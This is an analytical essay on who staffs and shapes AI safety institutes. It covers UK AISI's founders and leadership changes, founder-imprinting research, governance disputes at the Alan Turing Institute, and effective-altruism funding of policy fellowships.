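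In practice the division is less clear. In the invented study above, whoever writes the summary has to choose between "we found no significant effect" and "the model may have raised the success rate by half". Both are true, because the rise from 30% to 45% is an increase of half but is not statistically significant. A minister could be reassured by the first statement but alarmed enough by the second to call the company that evening. Scientists learn to be wary of false alarms, while people from security agencies worry more about missing an attack, so the choice may depend on who writes the summary. Including the interval and both interpretations in the briefing would help, though a busy minister may still ask for a one-word answer.

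Irving says some of his favourite experiences at the institute were meetings in which experts in machine learning, law, policy and the civil service worked out how the government should engage with AI. He also says he saw many cases of technical research informing key policy choices. Much of that activity is out of public view, and he asks readers to take it on trust: "I assure you it is happening".

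### Irving as a witness

Irving wrote his first essay in 2024, soon after he started, and the second in 2026, when he was about to leave. When he left DeepMind, he thought he was mostly giving up technical safety research to advise on policy, because such research seemed to fit better inside an AI company. In *Reflections on AISI* he calls this "a bad take" and says he had his "AI lab blinders on".

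He explains the mistake by noting that some research really is easiest inside a company, such as work that needs full access to the insides of the newest models. People who do that research can easily come to believe that it matters most. He argues that this belief, combined with cultural preferences and some groupthink, leads safety teams at labs to explore a fairly narrow range of strategies. No one has to bribe or instruct them. A recruit from a lab could bring the same narrow view to an institute and sincerely regard it as technical judgement.

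This part of his testimony carries some weight because it counts against his own earlier judgement and the companies where he made his career. It also suggests that a senior recruit can drop a lab's assumptions after joining an institute. But he doesn't say what changed his mind or how long it took, and one case cannot show that the institute has this effect on others.

His praise calls for more caution. He ended the 2024 essay by inviting readers to apply, and in the 2026 essay he seeks a successor for his own job. He planned to stay on as an adviser, so he had good reason to stay on good terms with the institute. His new argument for independent research also supports the nonprofit he was leaving to start. None of this makes him insincere, since people who believe in a place naturally recruit for it, but an essay meant to attract colleagues is unlikely to mention a feud between two teams.

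He also praises UK AISI as the first organisation he has known to be "so uniformly filled with people taking AI seriously". This is more reassuring for a prospective recruit than for anyone worried about a narrow outlook, since he finds groupthink in the labs but does not discuss whether the institute has any.

### Distrust between research communities

Some disagreements begin before people are hired. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They mainly studied research with human participants and why the field does so little of it, but some interviewees also talked about whom they trusted.

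A policy manager at a nonprofit complained that companies have a business incentive to present their models as extremely robust, and that people believe the companies because they have the best scientists. A student in technical research suspected that the AI safety community is somewhat prejudiced and tends to think good research hasn't come from traditional academia. Another academic said of a conference meant to bring the fields together that "the safety groups have money and presence".

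These individual remarks can't show how common the distrust is. Fourteen of the 17 interviewees worked in academia, two at nonprofit organisations, one in industry and none in government. The researchers recruited mainly through one conference, and people willing to be interviewed were probably more interested in human research than those who weren't.

The survey gives firmer evidence of a divide over methods. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often than the other groups. They also had a weaker preference for methods that involve people, such as testing a safeguard with users, over methods that don't, such as automated benchmarks. The gap was moderate. In the baseline scenarios, researchers who study AI's effects on society rated methods that involve people 0.74 points more useful than those that don't. Technical researchers' preference was 0.32 points smaller, so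 on average they still preferred methods that involve people in those scenarios. The disciplines also mostly agreed about how serious the risks were.

The institute's uplift studies look like a compromise between these camps. They test real people using a model, as social scientists want, and produce the kind of number machine-learning researchers trust. Bo and colleagues object that such trials measure how likely a harm is and can miss how it happens. Interviews with the novices might explain why six more of them succeeded, which is what the security specialist in the earlier example needed to know.

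Bo and colleagues also criticise the institute's funding, citing its Alignment Project and an OpenAI grant programme as examples of funding that mainly targeted technical work. They argue that technical wording in a funding call discourages researchers who study people from applying. An institute's shared way of working can therefore influence what outsiders choose to study.

Labs and universities also differ in what they expect from AI itself. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), another interview study, describes a "schism" between them. Academic participants said their institutions were sceptical because of decades of unfulfilled promises about AI and a peer-review culture that rewards criticism. People inside labs remember earlier arguments against rapid progress that turned out to be false. Lab participants also said "deep believers" tend to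 leave academia for the labs, so some of the gap may come from who moves rather than what the workplace teaches them.

When a model fails a dangerous task, an academic on the institute's staff may want to know whether the test was sound, while a colleague who used to work at an AI lab may assume that next year's model will succeed. An institute needs both reactions. Which one prevails in its reports probably depends on who leads the team and who edits the summary.

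### No outside study of an institute's staff

No independent ethnography or staff survey of an AI safety institute appears to have been published. An ethnography, in which a researcher spends months watching people at work, would be the most direct way to check many of insiders' claims. Without one, outsiders know little about whether testers and policy staff form separate groups, whether junior people dare to contradict senior ones, or whose wording is kept when a tester and an official disagree. They also can't tell whether Irving's contentment was typical.

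An observer could learn a good deal by comparing successive drafts of a single test report. If the conclusions became softer after a company commented, the observer could ask whether the company had corrected an error or merely objected. The drafts would also show whether the version sent to the minister kept the uncertainty in the researcher's first draft.

Sociologists have studied scientific laboratories in this way for decades. An AI safety institute would be harder to study because the observer would need security clearance and AI companies might object to an outsider seeing their unreleased models. A survey would be easier to arrange, at least at UK AISI. CAISI has a much smaller staff, so even an anonymous survey there might reveal who said what.

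## How a founding group keeps its influence

An institute's first staff decide how to run a test and what counts as a good result, and later recruits learn the job from them. Researchers who study organisations use the term "founder imprinting" when an organisation keeps features it acquired from its founders and the conditions of its founding.

### Founder imprinting

The idea comes from the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who argued in *Social Structure and Organizations* (1965) that organisations tend to keep the form that was normal when their industry began. Farming is older than the factory and still relied on unpaid family labour in the middle of the twentieth century. Railways developed with large clerical staffs and kept them. Stinchcombe gave three possible reasons for this. The old form may still suit the work best. People with a stake in it may defend it, often with the help of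 tradition. Or the organisation may have no competitor, so that being out of date does it little harm.

It is sensible for an institute to keep its founders' choices if those choices were good. The lack of competition is more worrying, because Britain has only one AI safety institute and no rival can take its budget by choosing better which risks to study.

Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik reviewed the later research in *Imprinting* (2013) and defined the term more strictly. An organisation is imprinted if it takes on features of its surroundings during a short period when it is unusually open to influence, and keeps them even after the surroundings have changed a great deal. This excludes many apparent cases. An institute that studied cyberattacks in 2023 may still study them in 2026 simply because AI systems have become much better at hacking.

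Marquis and Tilcsik also argue that such open periods can recur during major transitions in an organisation. UK AISI's renaming in 2025 and its move to the Cabinet Office in 2026 could therefore have given newer leaders a chance to have a lasting influence. People can also carry imprints, often from early in their careers. Irving's "AI lab blinders" would be an example, though he eventually overcame them.

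### The Stanford study of young technology firms

James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton ran the best-known test of whether founders' ideas last. From the mid-1990s their Stanford Project on Emerging Companies followed nearly 200 technology firms in Silicon Valley, most of them less than ten years old and with at least ten employees when they entered the study. The researchers asked founders how they had originally thought about employing people, and asked current chief executives the same about the present. The answers mostly fell into five models:

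| Model | Why people stay | Whom the firm hires | What keeps the work on track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | People with specific skills | Colleagues and shared culture |
| Star | Interesting work | People with exceptional potential | Professional standards |
| Commitment | Attachment to the firm | People who fit in | Colleagues and shared culture |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | People with specific skills | Formal rules |
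| Autocracy | Money | People with specific skills | Direct supervision |

Firms whose founders started with the bureaucratic model later employed more managers and administrators, relative to their size, than firms whose founders started with the commitment model.

Some firms did change their founders' model. In *Labor Pains* (2001), Baron, Hannan and Burton found that employee turnover rose after such a change and that the extra turnover hurt the firm's later performance. Departures were concentrated among the longest-serving staff, which the researchers attributed to "old guard disenchantment". Leaders therefore have a practical reason as well as a sentimental one to keep the founders' model, since dropping it risks losing the people who know most about the work.

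A firm that changes its model may already be in trouble or have just replaced its chief executive, and either could make people leave. Statistical controls only partly correct for this. The firms also needed customers to survive, which a public institute does not.

UK AISI does not fit any row of the table. Its skills tests resemble the engineering model, and its civil service rules resemble bureaucracy. Its 2023 recruiting pitch, as reported by Computer Weekly, was closer to commitment: "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." Three years later, the institute still asked for "mission orientation" in its advert for the chemical and biological post. This is a small but fairly clear case of a founding hiring norm that lasted.

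### What growth does to the founders' share

A simple model shows how hard it is for founders to stay in the majority as an institute grows, even if they like to hire people similar to themselves. All the numbers in the model are invented for illustration.

Suppose an institute starts with N₀ staff, of whom a share s₀ belong to the founding group, for instance former employees of one lab. A fraction r of later hires mirrors the current staff. The rest mirrors an outside pool of qualified people, in which the founding group has a share q. Nobody leaves. When the institute has grown to N staff, the founding group's expected share is

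s(N) = q + (s₀ − q)(N₀/N)^(1−r)

Each new hire belongs to the founding group with probability rs + (1 − r)q, a weighted average of the group's current share of the institute, s, and its share of the hiring pool, q. As long as r is below 1 and the group is more common inside the institute than in the pool, this probability is lower than s, so each hire slightly lowers the group's share on average. A higher r slows this decline but does not stop it.

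Suppose an institute grows from 20 to 100 people. The founding group makes up 60% of the original staff and 20% of the outside hiring pool.

| Fraction of hires that mirrors current staff (r) | Founding group's share at 100 staff | Size at which it falls below half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 27 staff |
| 0.5 | 38% | 36 staff |
| 0.8 | 49% | 85 staff |

Even if four in five hires match the existing mix, the founding group loses its majority before the institute reaches 100 people. It would keep its 60% share only if all hires did (r = 1).

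The founding group's share of staff falls faster if people leave at random, because each replacement is another chance to hire from outside. It falls more slowly if the newcomers who don't fit leave first, as Schneider's attrition step predicts.

The founders can do much more by changing the pool of candidates. If they write the job requirements so that half of all qualified candidates come from their own group (q = 50%), the group will still make up 52% of the staff at 100 people, even if hiring panels don't favour people like themselves (r = 0).

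Growth at UK AISI was much faster than in this example. Its parent department had one AI researcher in June 2023, and a year later AISI's *Fourth progress report* reported more than 30 at the institute. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, about a departing member of the institute's strategy staff, says the institute grew from dozens to hundreds of staff over roughly the next two years. The first few people could not have dominated an institute of that size by numbers alone.

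### What can outlast a majority

**Senior posts** are the most obvious way for a minority to keep influence. A group with 28% of the staff might hold four of the six top jobs, and those six people decide who leads each team and which results go to ministers. At UK AISI, senior leaders also interview candidates near the end of the hiring process, so a founder who keeps a senior post can help choose new recruits.

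An institute's first research agenda creates jobs, and the people in those jobs become experts with a reason to continue the work. An institute that begins with a biology team will have biologists who can explain why biology needs more money, but nobody at the same meeting to argue for a risk that has no team. This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith, and the biologists may be right.

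**Tools** can preserve founders' choices after the founders leave. Inspect makes automated tests the easiest kind to run, but it probably has little influence on what people test, since a programmer can use it to test almost any ability that a computer can score.

**Hiring standards** decide who counts as qualified, which is the q in the model. In early 2024 the AI Safety Institute reported that its "core KPI", or main measure of progress, was the total years of frontier AI experience in its team, which had grown from 150 to 168 between November and January. A researcher with ten years at DeepMind would add ten years to that total, while an official with twenty years in biosecurity would presumably add none. A manager who wanted to raise the total would look first to the labs and a few university groups.

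The KPI may not have controlled hiring tightly. AISI's *Third progress report* says the institute took on 23 researchers after October. Unless experienced people left at the same time, an increase of 18 years suggests that many of the newcomers had little frontier experience. The KPI is better evidence of what the founders valued than of whom they hired.

### Who founded UK AISI

In September 2023, Security on Screen carried the announcement of the taskforce's first research leads, both academics. Yarin Gal of Oxford became its first research director, and David Krueger of Cambridge advised on its research programme before the Bletchley summit. Jade Leung from OpenAI and Rumman Chowdhury from the nonprofit Humane Intelligence had joined by the end of October.

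techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce* lists the first external advisory board, which had seven members:

- Yoshua Bengio, an academic and one of the best-known AI researchers;
- Paul Christiano, head of the nonprofit Alignment Research Centre, who had previously run a safety team at OpenAI;
- Anne Keast-Butler, director of GCHQ;
- Matt Collins, Deputy National Security Adviser;
- Alex van Someren, Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security;
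- Helen Stokes-Lampard, a leader of the medical profession; and
- Matt Clifford, a technology investor and the Prime Minister's representative for the summit.

None of the seven people on the list worked for a frontier lab at the time, and three held national security posts. Some members and early partner organisations also had ties to effective altruism.

The people who ran the organisation had a different background again. According to the government's profile *Ollie Ilott*, the founding director had been a senior official in the Prime Minister's private office. Henry de Zoete, then the Prime Minister's AI adviser, led work to set up the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. Nate Burnikell, a career civil servant, was the taskforce's head of safety.

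The closest thing to a founding group was a circle around No. 10 in 2023 that included officials and technology investors, and its members did not all come from one lab or university. Ian Hogarth, Clifford and de Zoete had all invested in technology companies, which raises a separate question about their financial interests. Investors don't fit neatly under labs, government, academia or nonprofits, so a count of staff by origin could easily miss them.

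### The leadership in 2026

| Role | 2023 to early 2024 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Ian Hogarth | Ian Hogarth |
| Director | Oliver Ilott, from No. 10 | Henry de Zoete, who led the institute's creation |
| Research leads | Yarin Gal, David Krueger, Rumman Chowdhury | Chris Summerfield, Pawan Mudigonda |
| Chief technology officer | Jade Leung | None listed |
| Nate Burnikell's post | Head of safety | Chief strategy officer |
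| Jade Leung's post | Chief technology officer | Vice-chair |

Four of the six leaders named on the AI Security Institute's website, Hogarth, de Zoete, Leung and Burnikell, were involved in its work by the end of 2023. Summerfield was a research director by the fourth progress report, and only Mudigonda arrived later. That is a lot of continuity for a body that has since changed its name, its department and most of its staff.

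The first research leads did not stay. Within months, the AI Safety Institute reported that Krueger was returning to academia and advocacy, and that Chowdhury would collaborate in other ways so she could focus on other projects. Gal is no longer among the named leaders, and Irving, who arrived soon after them, left in 2026. Researchers can return to universities, labs and nonprofits, and some academics may never have meant to stay. The people who kept or regained senior posts at UK AISI were mainly officials and advisers.

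### GCHQ and No. 10

Ilott, the founding director, was promoted in August 2025 to interim director general for AI in the institute's parent department, where he continued to oversee the institute. Adam Beaumont from GCHQ replaced him as interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

MLex's *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* described Beaumont's appointment as a step towards security and defence and away from safety. But GCHQ had a seat on the first advisory board two years earlier, so his appointment did not introduce an interest that the founders had excluded. Running the institute is a bigger role than advising it, but he stayed less than a year. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that he returned to GCHQ in August 2026, when de Zoete became director.

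The government's profile *Nate Burnikell* shows that he had worked at the institute since the taskforce, most recently as deputy director of the research unit. De Zoete left government in July 2024 and returned in March 2026 as a part-time adviser before taking over the institute. UKTN gave the wrong impression of both by describing them as joining the institute.

De Zoete's return is hard to explain as founders favouring one of their own. Trendall (2026), in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, describes him as once a key ally of leading figures in the previous Conservative administration, but a Labour government brought him back. Ministers may have wanted one of the few people who had already done this kind of work. In a small field, the same people can keep returning even when nobody in the founding group controls the appointments.

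### Jade Leung's move to vice-chair

In September 2026, Leung moved from chief technology officer to vice-chair, a part-time role in which she gives strategic advice. The Cabinet Office credits her with helping to build the institute's technical research capability and programme of work. As chief technology officer, she could influence which projects went ahead and whom the institute hired. Her influence now depends on how much weight Hogarth and de Zoete give her advice.

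The teams she helped to build remain, and so do the people who joined them while she was in charge. If imprinting is strong, the research programme should change slowly without her as its manager, but it could change within a year or two if her influence depended mainly on her post. It is too early to tell, and the effects of her move will be hard to separate from those of a new director, who arrived only a few weeks earlier.

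### What remains of the first agenda

In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce argued that a neutral third party should develop the tests, because otherwise companies might be "marking their own homework". It singled out AI that could model biology. *Second progress report* (Hogarth, 2023) counted 11 partner organisations working on biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by AI systems.

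Clifford gave MPs a broader account of safety in November 2023 (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). He said it meant, first, what powerful systems can do and who has access to them, and second, whether the systems act as their users intend. Asked directly, he agreed that unacceptable bias was also a safety risk. The summit had also discussed election interference and misinformation.

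The institute currently lists cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience as examples of its research areas. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that work on chemistry and biology also continues. The original interest in misuse and loss of control remains, as does some of the interest in social harm, through the work on human influence and resilience. Bias is no longer listed.

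The government's political reasons for emphasising security in 2025 may explain the loss of bias as a research topic at least as well as Chowdhury's early departure does. Her departure might have contributed, since the taskforce had recruited her for her expertise in social harms. But Krueger left at about the same time, and work on alignment, his field, grew afterwards.

The survival of the other topics doesn't prove imprinting either, since a new institute with no ties to the taskforce would probably study them too. Better evidence would be a founding topic that kept its staff after tests repeatedly found little danger, or a new risk that could not get a team despite strong evidence. The institute's website doesn't break down staff or money by topic, so outsiders can't easily look for either.

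The original agreement with the companies may be a clearer imprint. Clifford told MPs that leading developers had agreed to let governments test their next models before release. He said testers should at least get a model in the form the public would get, so a model released as a chatbot could be tested as a chatbot. The agreements also included "logging-free access", under which the companies would not use the testers' inputs in future versions. No law required any of this, and there was little time before new models arrived in 2024. That deadline has long passed and the models have changed enormously, but access is still voluntary. The lasting arrangement fits what Marquis and Tilcsik mean by an imprint better than the survival of any research topic does, though a government that prefers voluntary agreements could have kept it for its own reasons.

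On the public evidence, the Stanford explanation doesn't fit Irving's departure with several alignment researchers in June 2026 well, because he left full of praise for the institute. His departure superficially resembles the old guard leaving the Stanford firms after a change of model, since the institute had put more weight on security the year before.

### The Alan Turing Institute

The founders of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, had a veto, which no founder of UK AISI has. Five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, UCL and Warwick) founded the institute in 2015 with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public research funder, according to *The Alan Turing Institute*, a page from C2D3, a data science centre at Cambridge.

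A former insider called the five universities "customers and suppliers" in *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025), a hostile essay about the institute. The universities paid money in, helped to govern the institute, and received research grants from it. Each also appointed a liaison director whose real job, according to the essay, was to win as much money as possible for their own university. A mirror of Alec Muffett's blog carries the essay under his name, but the original is almost certainly by Alex Chalmers, who writes the newsletter Chalmermagne.

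The essay supports this with figures for 2019. The five founders paid in £5 million and received £9.8 million in grants, while universities that had joined later paid in £8 million and received less than £4 million. But one year may not be typical. The essay also says that the founders made a loss in their first couple of years, so the newer partners may have been at the same early stage. EPSRC had also chosen the five from more than 20 universities that entered a competition, and strong research groups would be expected to win more grants. To show favouritism, someone would have to compare the quality of the winning and losing proposals.

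The evidence about governance is firmer. EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), by an independent panel, found that the founding agreement involved the board in operational decisions and gave every board member a veto, which had made decisions slow and change difficult. The panel saw a risk that the board over-represented the founding universities, and said the arrangements were "hard to justify", particularly since those universities no longer provided core funding. That funding had been part of the original reason for their power.

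The Turing case also shows that founders can keep their influence after becoming a small minority. The institute's network grew to more than 60 universities, which left the founders as fewer than one in ten of its university partners. According to the essay, they still held a majority of the board seats.

The panel had some stake in the outcome. Its three university members came from Loughborough, Oxford Brookes and the London School of Economics. None of these universities was a founder, and universities outside the original five stood to gain from a more open institute. EPSRC, which commissioned the review, was a founder and a board member. A separate audit for the review was milder. It found that the governance system was good but could be improved, though it too said the institute needed to negotiate new constitutional documents with its founders.

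Criticism also came from inside a founding university. In his slides *Ten years of Turing* (2025), the Cambridge computer scientist Jon Crowcroft calls the initial setup "daft – exclusive, and fragmented at same time!" This counts for more than a complaint from a university that was left out, because Cambridge benefited from the arrangement. But he also criticized the reviewers' report as badly ambiguous and complained that the government was undermining the institute's research independence.

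### The institute's reply and what followed

The panel made further core funding conditional on a new constitution. It wanted an independent board on which no single member had a veto, and set a deadline of the end of 2024. In a reply printed with the review in March 2024, the institute's chief executive, Jean Innes, welcomed the recommendations and wrote that the constitutional documents had been "significantly updated and streamlined" as the panel and EPSRC required. She also quoted the panel's praise for the institute's research, which the essay largely leaves out. The founders' arrangement had lasted about nine years and changed when the main funder threatened to withhold money.

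The institute's problems continued after the founders' control ended, which suggests that their control was not the main cause. UKRI, the national funding body to which EPSRC belongs, summarised a later midterm assessment in *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. The assessment again found scientific excellence but concluded that strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". The recommendations included clearer governance and board seats for key stakeholders, both similar to recommendations made in 2024.

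The founders' influence may have survived the new constitution through the programmes and staff they left behind. But the institute had other problems. The 2024 panel found that single-year funding from EPSRC had prevented long-term planning, and the essay itself blames the government for giving the institute vague goals and then adding new ones. The essay quotes an insider who complained of "institutional capture by sociology", which is a different accusation from capture by five universities and somewhat weakens the claim that the universities ran everything.

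Its probable author, Chalmers, has also judged the institute too quickly. An article by Chalmers (2025), dated 14 August, said the institute had decided to ignore a minister's letter asking it to change its focus. The institute agreed to the demand the next day, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025).

Partners may resist when an institute tries to end its work with them. Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025) records a September 2025 question from a member of the House of Lords about claims that universities were threatening legal action over cancelled partnerships. The minister replied that the institute was consulting on concentrating its work on fewer projects and was an independent legal entity. The exchange doesn't establish that anyone sued, or that the universities were founders.

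## The AI safety movement and its funders

Critics of the AI safety institutes argue that the institutes' first experts came from a small community that worries about catastrophic AI risk and has many ties to effective altruism, and that these experts brought the community's priorities with them. In this account, the community was a founding group without formal rights, unlike the universities that founded the Alan Turing Institute, which held their power under a written agreement.

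### The argument and the usual reply

Until about 2022, few people studied whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and a handful of donors paid for much of the work. ChatGPT then made the subject urgent for governments, which wanted expert staff within months and hired the people they could find. The critics say these recruits decided which risks were serious, designed the first tests and helped choose the next recruits. They could do this sincerely, without instructions from any donor. If the resulting agenda served the movement more than the public, that would be cultural capture, and founder imprinting could preserve it after the first recruits left.

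Such a group might also fail to notice its own mistakes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers and funders who live and work close together in London and the San Francisco Bay Area and often have friends or partners at the labs. Many publish on LessWrong, a web forum, and skip peer review. The article also describes the career of Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and later became head of safety at the US institute. The center's testing project became METR, a separate nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Christiano is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving, which is the movement's best-known funder and also the main funder of Transformer.

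The usual reply is that these people were among the few who had studied the problem. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe". In 2023, an institute that wanted someone with experience testing models for dangerous abilities had few places to look outside the labs.

This explains why governments hired these people to test for catastrophic risks, but not why governments chose to test for those risks. Many academics had worked on bias, misinformation and surveillance for years, so an institute devoted to those harms could easily have found staff. The dispute is therefore about who set the priorities, and whether other experts would have set different ones.

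### Ahmed and colleagues' study

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began studying the AI safety community in 2022. Their article, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), appeared in the journal First Monday. An epistemic culture is a group's habits for producing knowledge and deciding what to believe.

To find out who worked on AI safety, the researchers began with the grants of the FTX Future Fund, the short-lived foundation of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. They then analysed web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one community, whose recruitment and research reinforce each other. Its members have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives it a steady influence on public debate about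 AI.

The article opens with a fictional student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* (Nick Bostrom's book about machines smarter than people) and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads safety research on the AI safety community's forums. Prizes can reach people with weaker ties to the community, since anyone may compete to answer a question it has chosen.

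In the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that recruits to the movement came mostly from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. They posted research on forums without peer review and quickly built on each other's work because they felt the matter was urgent. An institute that hired mainly from this group would get many programmers and few sociologists.

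She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that money brought in outsiders. Some FTX grants paid for computer science professors to take a term off teaching, and the professors saw these as ordinary research grants. She also said that people on the forums had advised each other not to mention links to effective altruism. Others told her that they liked the community but did not agree with all its ideas. A grant or a friendship is therefore poor evidence of what someone believes, which matters for the accusations against individuals below.

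*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research (2026)*, which proposes a code of research conduct, draws a warning about intellectual monoculture from the study. It points to the community's reliance on trust and reputation, and to a fairly small group's large influence on policy.

The study is limited evidence about the institutes. Ahmed and her colleagues set out to describe one community and did not examine others in depth, so they cannot show that AI safety is more insular than, say, AI ethics. They also did not study the staff of any institute.

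The special issue's editors told Hendrix that they had gathered papers that had struggled to get published, partly because earlier reviewers thought them too negative or too sweeping. The contributors then reviewed each other's work in what one editor called a "supportive" process. The study may still be right, but like the forum posts it describes, it was reviewed mainly by people who broadly shared its outlook.

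### The money

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until recently. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The table shows some of its earlier grants. The fellowship figure comes from Open Philanthropy, and the rest from Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023).

| Recipient | Amount | Date |
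|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for safety work | $30 million | 2017 |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | $97 million in two grants | Before its 2019 launch, and 2021 |
| Technology policy fellowship | $2,869,940 | January 2022 |
| Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit | $5.2 million | Late 2022 |
| RAND, a think tank, for AI and biosecurity | $15.5 million in two grants | April and May 2023 |

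Funding has grown since then. Transformer counted more than $205 million in funding from Coefficient Giving since January 2024 for groups working on advanced AI. The $160 million grant to Resolution, the nonprofit that Irving helped to found, is slightly larger than all the grants in the table combined.

None of the grants in the table went to a government institute. They could influence one indirectly, because think tanks advise governments on what an institute should do and nonprofits train people it may hire. In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee from both parties complained to NIST that it had not announced a competition for planned research grants connected to the new US institute. According to VentureBeat, the complaint centred on a possible grant to RAND. RAND's spokesman had told Politico that strict guidelines stop any funder from influencing its findings.

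Some critics think the movement and the labs have the same interests. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and in 2023 a senior Open Philanthropy officer sat on the company's board. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would help introduce licences that only the leading companies could get.

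Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that such rules would burden rich companies and spare smaller ones. He rejected the idea that money motivated Open Philanthropy's staff or grantees, and Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy. Despite a shared social circle, the companies disagreed on licensing. OpenAI's chief executive had urged Congress to adopt it, while an Anthropic co-founder opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

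### Training programmes and fellowships

Donors close to effective altruism fund much of the training for new safety researchers. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, pairs people early in their careers with mentors. Transformer reports that applications rose about twentyfold in three years and that MATS is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Given this growth, many trainees probably have no earlier tie to the movement, although their mentors may pass on its ideas about which problems matter.

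Fellowships lead more directly into government. Open Philanthropy paid for the 2022 fellows' training, mentoring and full-time posts at organisations that worked on AI or biosecurity policy. Its call for applications sought people with an interest in the long-term effects of these technologies, or with relevant experience or expertise. A new nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, then took over the programme.

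Horizon now funds fellows for one or two years at $78,000 to more than $190,000 a year, according to an advert on a Rutgers job board. The advert lists the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent department, among past hosts. Commerce also runs the census and the weather service, so a placement there may not involve testing AI. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay the salaries of people who work in the federal government.

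The Horizon Institute for Public Service received $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024, according to Grantable's summary of tax filings. The largest donor was Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, with $11.8 million. Horizon says it takes no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs.

Politico reported in October 2023 that Horizon fellows worked for three senators leading on AI legislation. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and said fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has specific policy interests. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the story in Fortune, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence.

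Horizon named fellows on its website, and Open Philanthropy published its grant and a list of fellows and hosts, so "covertly" is too strong. But an official who met a fellow at work might not know who paid the fellow's salary, and the disclosure Skaggs demanded would fix that.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the programme does not pursue particular policies or screen for belief in long-term AI risks. Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy sought candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also said that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. The two accounts are compatible, because someone can be interested in a risk without believing that it is high. However, people who think the whole subject is a distraction are unlikely to apply.

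Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that everyone who had finished the fellowship remained in policy or public service. Founders Pledge recommends Horizon to donors, so it has a reason to present this as success. A critic could take the same figure as evidence that a temporary grant can produce permanent officials. The fellows work for both parties. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counts nine in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

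Their presence did not give the movement control of Congress. Politico later described a counter-campaign by IBM, Meta, Nvidia and others in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. Representative Ted Lieu, who had once said that advanced AI "freaked" him out, was by then co-chair of the House AI task force. He said he would need to know what the threat was before legislating.

### The dispute over Paul Christiano

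VentureBeat reported a crisis at NIST in March 2024, on the day Senate leader Chuck Schumer announced up to $10 million for the US institute. Two anonymous sources said that staff and scientists were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Christiano. One said managers had rushed him through the hiring process and nobody had known until that day. According to the article, the order came from Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, and staff feared that Christiano's links to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity.

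Readers soon questioned the story. It did not say how many people had threatened to resign or whether the sources worked at NIST, and no letter or named employee supported it. An employee might well ask a reporter to hide their workplace, so the vagueness doesn't prove the story false.

Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, the only person who commented under his own name, partly supported both sides. President Biden's executive order on AI required NIST to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Kaushik called Christiano "extremely qualified" for that work. He also understood why scientists at an agency known for careful measurement were uneasy about tests for hypothetical risks. In a separate post, he said the order's deadlines required quick hiring, a possible innocent explanation for the alleged rush.

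In April 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* named Christiano head of AI safety. His job was to design and run tests of frontier models, focusing on abilities that concern national security. No resignation in protest appears to have become public. Transformer still described him as head of safety after the institute became CAISI.

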